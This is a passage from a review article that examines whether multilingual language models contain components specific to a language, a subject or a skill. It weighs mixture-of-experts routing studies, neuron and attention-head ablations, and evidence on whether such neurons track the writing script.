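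The threshold of 0.3 is also high. Qwen3 runs 8 of its 128 experts on each token, so its average expert runs on about 6% of tokens, while a specialised one must run on at least 30%. Raising the threshold can only remove experts from the language and subject lists, so the overlap would stay at zero, but lowering it could add experts to both. The reported zero overlap therefore rules out experts with a strong preference for both a language and a subject, but many experts could still have a mild preference for both.

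### Steering the router

Bandarkar and colleagues then tested whether these experts affect performance. Switching off non-English experts caused large drops in the early and late layers but did little harm in the middle layers. The pattern was reversed for mathematics and medicine experts.

Switching experts off never improved a model, so the researchers tried raising experts' router scores. While a model did a task in other languages, they raised the scores of the middle-layer experts it used for the same task in English. They added half a standard deviation to the scores for some models and raised them to the maximum for others. The table shows average accuracy in 10 non-English languages for mathematics and 13 for medicine.

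| Model | Layers changed | Mathematics experts promoted | Mathematics score | Medicine experts promoted | Medicine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8–35 of 48 | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 23 | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 2 | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 4–19 of 24 | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 6 | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The gains are statistically significant across languages, but results for individual languages vary a lot. GPT-OSS gained 9.6 points in Swahili mathematics, while Qwen3 lost 4.4 in Thai. English mathematics scores fell slightly in all three models. The researchers tuned the threshold and the strength of the change for each model, which may explain part of these small gains.

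The contrast between layers is harder to explain by tuning. Extending the change slightly beyond the middle layers lowered scores, and promoting non-English experts near the input and output as well tended to cancel the gains. The models apparently have middle-layer experts that could help with a task in Swahili, but the routers don't use them enough.

### Removing a language's own experts

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested detachability more directly, using Qwen3-30B-A3B and ten languages. In each layer, the researchers took the 15 experts that ran most often for each language, and called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of its use. If all ten languages used an expert equally, each would account for 10%.

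Experts exclusive to one language were common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle. German, French and other well-resourced languages had few. The paper's main text lists English and Chinese as having the most, but an appendix contradicts this and lists the low-resource languages.

Chen and colleagues then stopped the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts in the first five, five middle or last five layers. The table shows accuracy on translated school mathematics problems and the share of answers written in the right language.

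| Language | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, first five masked | Accuracy, middle five masked | Right language, intact | Right language, last five masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 97.6% | 24.8% |
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| French | 86.4% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 3.6% |
| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 95.2% | 89.2% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

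The model misread the problems without its early Bengali experts. Without its late French experts, it solved about as many problems as before but almost never answered in French. Similarly, the model without its Chinese neurons kept writing about Everest, but in a mixture of languages. Results in English again barely changed.

The experts are less exclusive than the name suggests. Masking Bengali's early experts lowered accuracy in the other seven languages by an average of 2.7 points, but the loss was concentrated in Swahili, which fell by 20.4 points. Masking Swahili's early experts lowered Bengali by 12 points. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, so they may share experts that serve languages the model handles poorly. A 40% cut-off allows this sharing, because up to 60% of an "exclusive" expert's use can come from other languages.

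Chen and colleagues also steered the middle layers, but towards experts that English or Chinese uses. Average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems in six other languages rose by 1.9 points with English experts and by 0.7 with Chinese ones. Steering the early or late layers lowered average accuracy. This supports the result of Bandarkar and colleagues using a different way of choosing experts, though the figures are for whichever steering strength worked best. Chen and colleagues say that steering works better between related languages. Swahili gained 7.2 points from English, but German, the closest relative of English among the six, gained nothing from English and 0.8 points from Chinese.

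### Counting shared experts

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) listed the experts that ran most often for each language in the same Qwen3 model and compared the lists (*Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*). Overlap again runs from 0 (no shared experts) to 1 (identical lists).

| Language | Overlap with English, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
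|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

Zheng and colleagues say these layer results largely confirm those of Bandarkar and colleagues. The drop towards the output appears in every row. The rise from the early to the middle layers is large for Swahili and Bengali, but Japanese and Russian share about as many experts with English near the input as in the middle.

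They also report that high- and low-resource languages use almost entirely separate experts, which they call routing isolation. The evidence for this is weaker, because it compares each language's top 30 experts from the whole model. Qwen3 has 6,144 experts, so two random lists of 30 would share any experts only about 14% of the time. English and Chinese, both high-resource, also share almost none of their top 30.

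If a method finds the right experts for a language, training only those experts should efficiently improve the model's performance in that language. Zheng and colleagues trained selected experts, froze the rest of the model, and report gains of up to 10.85 points on a question-answering test. The largest gain was for Bengali in Phi-3.5-MoE, where the score rose from 36.0 to 46.9. Training 16 random experts raised it to 41.9, and training the 16 most active experts raised it to 49.5. In Qwen3, the selected experts beat random ones by 0.7 points in Bengali. These results give little reason to think that the selection found experts specific to Bengali.

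Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) make a better case with a similar experiment in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*. They first trained OLMoE on another 35 billion tokens in English and six other languages. They then adapted it to six new languages. For each one, they trained a few experts in the last two layers, choosing those tied to a related language the model had already learned, such as the Spanish experts for Catalan.

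| Experts trained | Average accuracy on a grammar test |
|---|---|
| None | 76.9% |
| Random experts, same number as the language-specific ones | 73.8% |
| Language-specific experts | 78.7% |
| 20 language-specific experts per layer | 77.7% |
| Language-specific experts plus five widely shared ones per layer | 83.6% |

The choice of experts matters here, since training random ones made the model worse. But adding shared experts helped more than adding more language-specific ones, so the model needs both kinds to learn a language, even in the last layers.

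Khandelwal and colleagues also tracked how routing changed during the first stage of training. The original OLMoE sent all non-English languages to much the same experts in its final layer. With training, routing came to differ more between languages in the last layers but changed little in the middle layers. Divergence was lowest in the first layer, so OLMoE showed only the late half of the pattern in Qwen3. Part of this difference may arise because they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence without correcting for entropy, and the uncorrected measure tends to make later layers look more distinct.

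Languages with more tokens in common had more similar routing, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between token overlap and routing divergence. Language family predicted similarity much less well. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and have very similar routing, while English and Dutch share about 9% and have different routing. Some "language" experts may therefore specialize in a script or vocabulary rather than a language.

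### The older, mixed record

Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about whether experts specialise by language. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a series of open mixture-of-experts models and plotted where the router sent different kinds of text. The router spread tokens from books, code, scientific papers and web pages almost evenly over the experts, and its routing looked similar across four programming languages. It spread translated talks in 12 human languages less evenly, and related languages often shared experts. Simplified and traditional Chinese tokens both went more often to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean tokens both went more often to expert 14.

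Xue and colleagues traced this to individual tokens. The router sent the token "ed" to the same few experts whatever word it belonged to, and such assignments formed early in training. Languages mostly use different tokens, so routing by token also separates languages. Topics in English share most of their tokens, which would explain why their routing looked alike. But token identity can't be the whole explanation in newer models, because Bengali and English share few tokens and their routing still converges in the middle layers of Qwen3.

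Fan, Messmer and Jaggi reported the opposite result for languages in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices* (2024). They trained small models with four experts per layer on English, German, French and Italian Wikipedia. In one version, the router at each layer chose experts once for a whole sequence of text, so every token in the sequence went to the same experts in that layer. Routing in these models was much the same for all four languages but varied weakly by topic.

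The researchers also tried assigning one expert to each language by hand, but this brought no advantage. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 11.7 with this assignment and 11.6 when the model learned a single routing choice for each sequence.

### What differs between the studies

Whether a model routes by token or by sequence explains most of the disagreement. When Fan and colleagues routed each token separately, the languages went to different experts and the preference by topic disappeared. They suspect this is because the tokenizer splits each language differently. The data were the same, so the contrary result applies to sequence-level routing. The models that Bandarkar and colleagues studied all route token by token. However, Fan and colleagues' experiment was small and covered only four European languages in the same script.

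Load balancing, which penalises uneven use of experts, could also affect what a study finds. The penalty's effect depends on how much text developers average over. As *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) explains, OpenMoE applied the penalty within small batches, whose tokens often came from a single domain. This forced the model to spread every domain over all its experts. Qwen3 applies it across a much larger batch, which leaves experts free to specialise. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) found that a stronger penalty removed more information about the domain from the routing.

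OpenMoE's experts nevertheless specialised by language under the same penalty. This may be because its training data contained very little non-English text, so the penalty did little to spread that text evenly among them. Xue and colleagues did find that multilingual text overfilled some experts, which made the model skip many later tokens. If this explanation is right, OpenMoE's contrast between languages and domains comes partly from its training mix and is weaker evidence of how language models generally divide their work.

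The training mix also affects how later models use their experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* found that two models sent Hebrew to a narrow group of experts in their last layers. After further training on about 60% Hebrew and 40% English, the models spread Hebrew across more experts and used more of the same experts for both languages. Some narrow "language experts" may therefore be a sign that a model has seen too little of a language. In OLMoE, by contrast, languages came to share fewer experts in the last layers during training. The two results may be compatible, because the Hebrew study compared one language with English, while much of the change in OLMoE was between non-English languages that had previously shared the same experts.

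*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared 60 training runs, some with up to 200 languages, and found that adding languages didn't consistently make routing more dependent on language. Routing again tended to be most similar across languages in the intermediate layers.

The random seed may also affect how experts specialise. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) trained English–German models and examined which experts handled different kinds of words and grammar. When the models saw both languages from the start, this specialisation developed mainly in one language, and the seed determined which. Introducing the languages in stages made the specialisation more balanced and stable. The main conditions used only two seeds, but the result gives reason to doubt that a map of one model's language experts would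 hold for a second training run.

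## Do subjects and skills have components of their own?

Most studies of language-specific neurons compare languages only with each other, so they can't show whether a subject like biology or a skill like arithmetic is less separable than a language. Armstrong and colleagues looked for language-specific neurons and for subject- or skill-specific neurons in the same models with the same method, so theirs is the most direct test so far.

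### Languages and subjects under one method

They used instruction-tuned versions of three models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The subject texts were English exam questions in four groups: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other four domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each neuron n and domain d, the researchers calculated the share defined earlier:

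share(d, n) = M(d, n) / [M(1, n) + M(2, n) + M(3, n) + M(4, n)]

M(d, n) is the neuron's average activation on domain d, ignoring its sign. The researchers set aside the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because removing them damages everything. For each domain, they zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares (about 9,200 in Mistral). They measured the resulting damage and subtracted the damage done by removing a random set of the same size. The table shows the range across the three models.

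| Measure | Subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.60 | none of 939,008 | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Average damage to the target domain | 0.121 to 0.181 in accuracy | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Average damage to the other domains | 0.031 to 0.076 in accuracy | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |

For subjects, 99% of neurons had no share above 0.39. The largest language effect was in Mistral, where removing the Chinese set raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 nats on English.

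The paper gives two figures for the share of the possible damage that comes from removing the top 2% of neurons. Its list of contributions puts this at about 94% for all four language domains in all three models, but its results section gives an average of 72%. Only Chinese in Mistral comes near the higher figure. There, the damage levelled off at about 9.03 nats as the researchers removed more neurons, and removing the top 2% had already caused 95% of it. For the other domains, a substantial part of the damage came from removing neurons further down the ranking.

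Most of the neurons in the 2% sets were also not strongly selective. The four language and code sets together contain about 8% of a model's neurons, but at most 1.14% of the model's neurons have a share above 0.60. The count of strong specialists and the damage table therefore cover partly different neurons.

### How fair is the comparison?

The subject table measures accuracy, while the language table measures loss. Loss registers every small change in the probability of every token, but accuracy changes only when the model switches to a different answer, and it can't fall much below the level of guessing. A subject set could therefore do specific damage that doesn't show up in the accuracy scores.

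The subject table shows more separation between subjects than the paper suggests. The paper's text gives 2.4, the ceiling quoted earlier, as the highest ratio of damage on the target subject to damage on other subjects, but the averages in the table contradict this. In the model where damage to other subjects averaged 0.031, damage to the target averaged at least 0.121, so the ratio is at least 3.9. Removing a subject's neurons lowered average scores by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 on the others. Removing the elementary science neurons accounts for part of the damage to other subjects. It harmed all four subjects, probably because elementary science questions rely on everyday vocabulary. Languages still separate much more sharply, since removing one language's neurons did almost no damage on average to the other domains.

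Armstrong and colleagues' choice of texts also favours languages over subjects. The subject texts are all exam questions, but the English text comes from Wikipedia, the code from programming exercises, and the Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translations. Some "Spanish" neurons may respond to that kind of text more than to Spanish. Genre is unlikely to explain the whole language result, because the distribution method described earlier used Wikipedia text to choose neurons for every language and still produced a diagonal table. But it may explain part of the difference between languages and subjects in Armstrong and colleagues' results.

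Code is hard to classify because it separates as well as a human language does, but the neurons selected for it also matter for a skill. The researchers removed each set of neurons and gave the models 150 school mathematics problems written in English.

| Set removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
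| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

With only 150 problems, a five-point difference may be noise, and removing random neurons even appeared to help Qwen. Removing the code set lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than removing the random set did, which is too large a difference to be noise. Removing one language or code set barely changed the average loss on the others, so the models had not simply lost their English. The code neurons seem to serve something that programming and mathematics have in common.

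The Llama column also weakens the claim that the language sets are specific to languages. On problems that contained no Chinese, removing the Chinese set lowered the score by 10 points more than removing random neurons did. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama's Chinese training text contained more mathematics, but they did not measure this.

They conclude that separate neurons form for kinds of text that use different tokens, as Chinese and code do but biology and history don't. That would explain why code has its own neurons, but not why a skill exercised in ordinary English should depend on them.

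### Attention heads for mathematics

Attention heads provide stronger evidence that skills have components of their own. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head brings in information from earlier tokens in its own way. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads in total. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the few heads that a skill depends on.

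Testing every head separately would take 1,024 runs. Instead, the researchers switched off a different random group of heads in each of about 100 runs and recorded the accuracy each time. They then fitted a simple equation:

accuracy ≈ b + (sum of xⱼ over the heads j that were off)

Here b is the accuracy of the intact model and xⱼ is the estimated effect of switching off head j. The fitting procedure penalises large effects, so most of the xⱼ come out as zero. The skill depends most on the heads with the most negative values. This works with so few runs only if few heads matter and their effects are roughly additive.

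The researchers chose five heads using either school word problems (GSM8K) or bare sums (Arithmetic), and tested each set on both. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column averages four general tests of reading, reasoning and knowledge.

| Heads chosen on | Word problems | Bare sums | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
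| Bare sums | −37.2 | −67.2 | −0.2 |

Removing the heads chosen on one dataset did nearly as much damage on the other, and two heads appeared on both lists. Much of the effect came from two heads, in layers 15 and 16, and removing them alone lowered the word-problem score by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had already found the same two heads with a different method while working out how the model does arithmetic. One mostly attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

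The pattern also appeared in six Llama and Qwen models, where removing five mathematics heads lowered scores by 23 to 61 points on word problems and by at most 1.3 points on the general tests. The method found similarly specific heads for writing code, rhyming and swearing, though some of these effects varied widely between runs.

The rest of each list is less dependable. Bair and colleagues compared their results with a search that removed heads one at a time. With 100 runs, their method recovered half of that search's top two heads and a third of its top five. With 300 runs, it recovered two thirds of the top two and about half of the top five.

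The researchers also filtered out what they call universal heads, a few heads in the first two layers that many tasks depend on. Removing one of these from Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on the general tests. Without the filter, the lists of mathematics heads would have looked less specific to mathematics. The remaining heads are not enough for mathematics on their own, since models performed poorly when the researchers kept those heads and switched off most of the others.

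Bair and colleagues had much less success with subjects, which they studied using a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads for the three subjects overlapped, and no method produced a large drop in scores. In the two smaller Llama models, all three subjects depended on the same one or two heads. Removing one head reduced scores on both this test and MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, to the level of guessing, but left scores on other language tests intact. The researchers concluded that such heads handle multiple-choice questions about knowledge, whatever the subject.

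This could partly explain the flat rows in Armstrong and colleagues' table. One of the smaller models was Llama-3.2-3B, which they also used, and they too tested subjects with multiple-choice questions, many of them from MMLU. If answering such questions depends on a few shared components, disturbing those components would lower every subject's score together, so the subjects could look inseparable partly because the tests have the same format.

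### Are there subject experts?

The dispute over experts involves a similar problem. *The Illusion of Specialization* sorted MMLU questions into nine areas and recorded which experts three models relied on for each. The leading experts for any two areas overlapped by about 0.87 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas experts that specialised by subject would differ between areas such as mathematics and law. In each layer, the researchers looked for experts that ranked high in nearly every area and called them a "standing committee". These groups had two to five members in the layers reported in detail and received up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight.

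However, the study reads the routing at the last token of each question by default. The end of a multiple-choice question may look much the same in every subject, so a committee found there may handle answering rather than the subject itself. In a pilot experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the model's state at the final token grouped questions by the answer letter the model was about to give, not by content. They therefore removed the answer choices and averaged the state over the whole question.

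The study's masking experiment fits that reading. The researchers blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this cut accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12% and raised the share of questions the model didn't answer from 3% to at least 36%. They acknowledge that they did not block a comparison group of other experts used just as heavily, so the result shows only that the model depends on heavily used experts.

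Other researchers find that experts do specialise, but in things much narrower than a subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* used a language model to label each expert from the passages it affected most. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another responds to the administrative geography of Iran. The expert closest to covering a whole subject worked mostly on legal and patent documents. To test the labels for 30 experts in OLMoE, the researchers wrote new prompts that should activate each one. The intended expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the predicted word. On prompts written for other experts in the same layer, the router left the intended expert out 80% of the time.

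The researchers also divided the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's output departed from the average for its layer. Late experts stood out far more when the clusters were narrow, which the researchers take as evidence against broad subject experts. But dividing the same words more finely tends to reveal more departures from the average, which explains some of this difference, so the labels and the new prompts are better evidence.

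A single expert may also do several unrelated narrow jobs. For each expert, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted descriptions of all these features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject should have its features in one cluster, while 20 features scattered at random would fall into about 17. The average was 10.8 clusters per expert in OLMoE and 11.3 in GPT-OSS-20B, measured in one late layer of each model. The experts are therefore more coherent than a random assortment but cover far more than one topic.

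Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might produce such mixtures. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. And when training batches are small, the load-balancing penalty spreads each topic over many experts, as it did in OpenMoE. On either account, a model can have many specialised components without having an expert for biology.

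### Subject neurons inside mixed experts

If experts are mixtures, the neurons within them may still divide by subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* gives the best evidence that they do. The researchers scored every expert neuron in six models by how much it added to the hidden state:

importance = √(sum over tokens of [routing weight × activation]²) × output size

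A neuron's output size is the length of the vector of weights through which it changes the hidden state. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. All but code came both as ordinary text or answers and as multiple-choice questions, which made nine groups of 128 documents. The researchers split these in half and selected the most important neurons separately on each half.

When the researchers kept the top 6.25% of neurons, the two halves of a group shared 58% to 74% of them, depending on the model. Two different groups shared 15% to 24%, and random sets would share about 6%. The gap mostly remained when they scored only a handful of very common tokens that occur in every group, so differences in vocabulary can't be the whole cause.

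Both halves of a group come from the same datasets, though, so this is a weak test of replication. The two formats allow a harder test. The table gives averages over six models and four neuron-set sizes, with the last row calculated from the paper's figures. "Topic" here includes chat and Chinese.

| Texts compared | Neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Same topic, same format, new documents | 61% (ordinary text), 67% (multiple choice) |
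| Same topic, other format | 35% |
| Other topic, same format | 15% (ordinary text), 21% (multiple choice) |

Changing the format replaces many of the neurons, and changing the topic replaces even more. Cavus and colleagues cite a similar 2022 result from Wang and colleagues, who found that similar tasks shared more "skill neurons" than dissimilar ones.

The models also rely on the selected neurons. Removing the top 10% of neurons for code lowered scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models. Removing the top 10% for either format of mathematics lowered scores on school word problems to 1.1% or less. Removing a random 10% never lowered a score on any test by more than 16 points.

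But these experiments don't show that the sets are detachable, because the researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the set they had removed. A model without its mathematics neurons might be just as bad at history, because the method selects neurons that are important for mathematics even if the model also needs them for everything else. On average, only 28% to 40% of a group's neurons were selected for that group alone.

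The same neurons help explain why the expert studies disagree. Between 13% and 23% of experts contained more than their share of the neurons exclusive to a given group, and together they held 66% to 83% of those neurons. The router sent these experts tokens from every group, but more from their own. Researchers who looked only at routing could therefore report either that some experts receive more medical tokens or that some experts process tokens from every subject.

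### Neurons that predict false answers

The evidence is weakest for components behind a general tendency, such as giving false answers. When Cavus and colleagues ran the same search on three sets of questions, the lists of neurons only partly overlapped. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, half of the biomedical list, but no neuron appeared on all three. Even within one dataset, resampling the training examples changed the list considerably, with an average overlap between resampled lists of 0.45 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1.

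Their classifiers transferred between datasets better than the lists of neurons, which only partly overlapped. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random false answer above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on general trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on questions from web searches, so the signal was present in all three datasets.

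Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much poorer transfer. They trained classifiers in six domains, using five models of three to eight billion parameters. The classifiers scored 0.78 on average in the domain they were trained on but only 0.56 in other domains, with a clear drop in every model. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral judgements, so it mostly ranked right answers as wrong and wrong ones as right.

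The choice of tasks may account for the difference between the two studies. Cavus and colleagues' three datasets all consist of open questions with short factual answers. Vaddi and Vaddi included trivia, but also sentiment labels for financial news, yes-or-no moral judgements and the detection of flaws in code. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so the term covers errors as different as misjudging the tone of a headline and inventing a date. Their result is good evidence against a single set of neurons for all wrong answers, but weaker evidence that models invent facts differently in law and in science.

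Retraining the classifiers with a different random seed gave lists of neurons with an average overlap of 0.467. At that overlap, two lists of 100 neurons would share about 64. This is moderate stability for a test that changed neither the model nor the domain.

Switching the neurons off had little effect in either study. Vaddi and Vaddi found changes well below one percentage point, none statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect in Gemma, where accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, but removing random neurons from the same layers also lowered it, to 48.2%. Removing neurons that cause false answers would be expected to raise accuracy, not lower it. The neurons are useful as indicators of errors, but these results don't show that they cause them.

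These failures don't show that subjects and skills are less separable than languages, because the search methods also differed. Both studies used sparse classifiers, which choose almost arbitrarily among correlated neurons, while most language studies rank every neuron by its activity. A sparse classifier trained to recognise French might produce equally unstable lists of neurons.

### Where languages have the advantage

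Among feed-forward neurons, languages are easier to detach than academic subjects. Armstrong and colleagues' comparison is uneven, but a wide gap remains after correcting the subject ratio to 3.9 or more. Studies of languages alone also found that damage was mostly confined to one language or a few related ones. The difference applies to broad subjects in particular, since mathematics and programming behave differently from biology and history in almost every experiment here.

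There is no good evidence that the same individual neurons recur more reliably for languages than for subjects. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compares the neurons selected in two formats, for both a language (Chinese) and a subject (medicine). In five of the six models, the two medical groups shared more neurons (41% to 52%) than any other pair, including the two Chinese groups. The Chinese pair shared the most only in OLMoE, at 61%. The results in the other five models are the reverse of what we would expect if neurons recurred more reliably for languages, although the Chinese texts covered a wider range of topics than the medical ones, which may have lowered their overlap.

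The removal experiments support the same conclusion. Neurons chosen on multiple-choice mathematics were essential for writing out solutions in all six models, but neurons chosen on ordinary Chinese text were not always essential for Chinese exams. In Qwen3.5, removing the latter lowered one exam score only from 84% to 77%, while removing neurons chosen on Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37%. One wrong step can spoil a written solution, which makes it more fragile than an exam answer, so the mathematics and Chinese results aren't strictly comparable. Still, Chinese neurons also depend on the format of the text.

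Languages are probably still more likely than broad subjects to have their own experts. Several studies found experts near the input and output that mainly serve one language or a group of languages, while no one has found a convincing biology expert. But some experts specialize in narrow jobs such as closing brackets, and Bandarkar and colleagues identified a few mathematics experts that did not overlap with their language experts. It may be fairer to compare languages with narrow jobs than with broad subjects, but no study has tested which of those is easier to find again.

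There is no evidence for the claim from attention heads. Bair and colleagues' results for mathematics include two heads that separate research groups found by different methods, but they did not look for heads specific to Spanish or Chinese. For individual language neurons, the nearest equivalent to that agreement is a comparison of two selection methods on Llama-3.1-8B, in which 15% of the neurons on the combined list were selected by both.

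## Why language separates, and whether it is really script

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the gap between languages and subjects to the tokens in the training text, which they present as an interpretation of their results. They did not measure how many tokens their domains share or train models to test the idea, so evidence for each step has to come from elsewhere.

### The token argument

The argument has four steps:

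1. Different languages use largely different tokens.
2. Training on one language therefore changes mostly different weights from training on another.
3. Over billions of tokens, these changes build up neurons that serve a single language.
4. Subjects in the same language share most of their tokens. Biology and history therefore change much the same weights, and neither gets neurons of its own.

The claim that languages use different tokens is true of token frequencies but false if taken literally. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text in English and one other language. They measured how much of the other language's text consists of tokens that also occur somewhere in the English text. The share was 99% for Spanish and German, 87% for Turkish, 80% for Swahili, 71% for Chinese and 61% for Arabic. This method counts a token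 as shared even if it occurs only once in the English text, and English web pages contain many foreign names and quotations. Khandelwal and colleagues' figure of about 9% for English and Dutch shows how much the result depends on the counting method. Even when languages share a token, they can use it at very different rates. The token "de", for example, occurs in English text but is among the most common tokens in Spanish.

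The claim about weights holds most clearly at the model's input, where the model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. Training on a Chinese token changes that token's embedding and no others. Neurons in later layers process tokens from every language, but training adjusts a neuron's output weights roughly in proportion to its activation, so Chinese text barely changes the output weights of a neuron that is inactive on Chinese. A neuron's small accidental preference for one language could therefore reinforce itself.

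But a model could also use fewer neurons by turning "perro" and "dog" into similar hidden states in the first layers and processing both with the same neurons from there on. Different tokens therefore allow separate neurons without requiring them.

### How much the tokens differ

An example shows why languages and subjects might differ so much. Suppose four languages each have 1,024 tokens, no two languages share a token, and all 4,096 tokens are equally common. Someone guessing a token without knowing its language faces 4,096 possibilities, or 12 bits, since each bit halves the possibilities. Knowing the language reduces this to 1,024 possibilities, or 10 bits, a saving of 2 bits per token.

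Now suppose four subjects take 90% of their tokens from a common vocabulary, which they all use in the same way, and 10% from vocabularies of their own. Knowing the subject doesn't help with the common tokens. For the rest, it rules out three of the four special vocabularies, which again saves 2 bits. The average saving is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 bits per token

The language therefore tells us ten times as much about a token as the subject does.

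The example leaves out context. After a few words, a model can usually tell both the language and the subject, so neither saving applies in full to later tokens. The example also leaves out the names, digits and punctuation that languages share, and the different ways that subjects combine the same common words. Most importantly, it measures a property of the text rather than of the model's neurons, so a model could process two languages in the same middle layers even if they differed by 2 bits per token.

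### Code, Chinese and French

Code fits the argument fairly well, apart from its link to mathematics. Programs borrow many English words, but they use brackets, indentation and keywords in proportions not found in ordinary prose.

Chinese and Japanese also fit the script explanation. The languages are unrelated, but they share many written characters and therefore many tokens, which would explain the large group of neurons that serves both.

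French and Spanish are harder to explain because they separate despite using the same alphabet, sharing many word fragments and descending from the same language. The argument suggests that they should share many neurons, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves expect weaker separation where a language's tokens overlap heavily with those of English. But *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports only 129 neurons specific to French and Spanish together, equal to 13% of the number specific to French alone and 15% of the number specific to Spanish alone. Disabling either language's own set raised the loss on that language by at least 0.6 nats on Wikipedia text and did little damage to other languages.

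French and Spanish still use their shared tokens at very different rates, which a defender of the argument could point out. But biology and history texts also use some words at different rates, so the argument needs a threshold between these two pairs, and Armstrong and colleagues don't give one.

### Hindi in Latin letters

Writing Hindi in Latin letters changes the tokens but not the language or the words. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, April 2026) uses this to test whether "language" neurons respond to a language or to its writing system.

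The researchers took the same sentences in 11 languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Korean and Chinese, and used a program to convert them into Latin letters, once with diacritics (accents and similar marks) and once without. They ran the entropy method separately on the original text and each romanised version, then compared the resulting lists. They did this for neurons and for sparse-autoencoder features, mainly in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B.

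The overlap between the neuron lists for original and romanised text was typically below 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between romanised text and English was near zero. Romanised Hindi therefore activated mostly different neurons from both Hindi in its original script and English. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between original and romanised text peaked around layer 9, at only about 0.3.

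The pattern also held in larger models, with eight and nine billion parameters. These models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so the low overlap is not simply due to a failure to understand it.

Shuffling the words in each sentence, which keeps the tokens but destroys most of the grammar, had much less effect. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages in Cyrillic script, the overlap between the lists from before and after shuffling was often above 0.7. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so their results depend on how the program divided the sentences, but Korean and Russian use spaces and were also stable. Features for several Latin-script languages changed more, though their neurons remained fairly stable.

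These results are consistent with the neurons mostly recognising individual tokens, since a neuron that responds to common Hindi word fragments will respond to them whatever order they appear in.

### How different are the lists?

Verma and colleagues call the lists nearly disjoint, which overstates the result at the upper end of their range. Two lists of 100 neurons with an overlap of 0.3 have 46 in common, far more than chance would produce.

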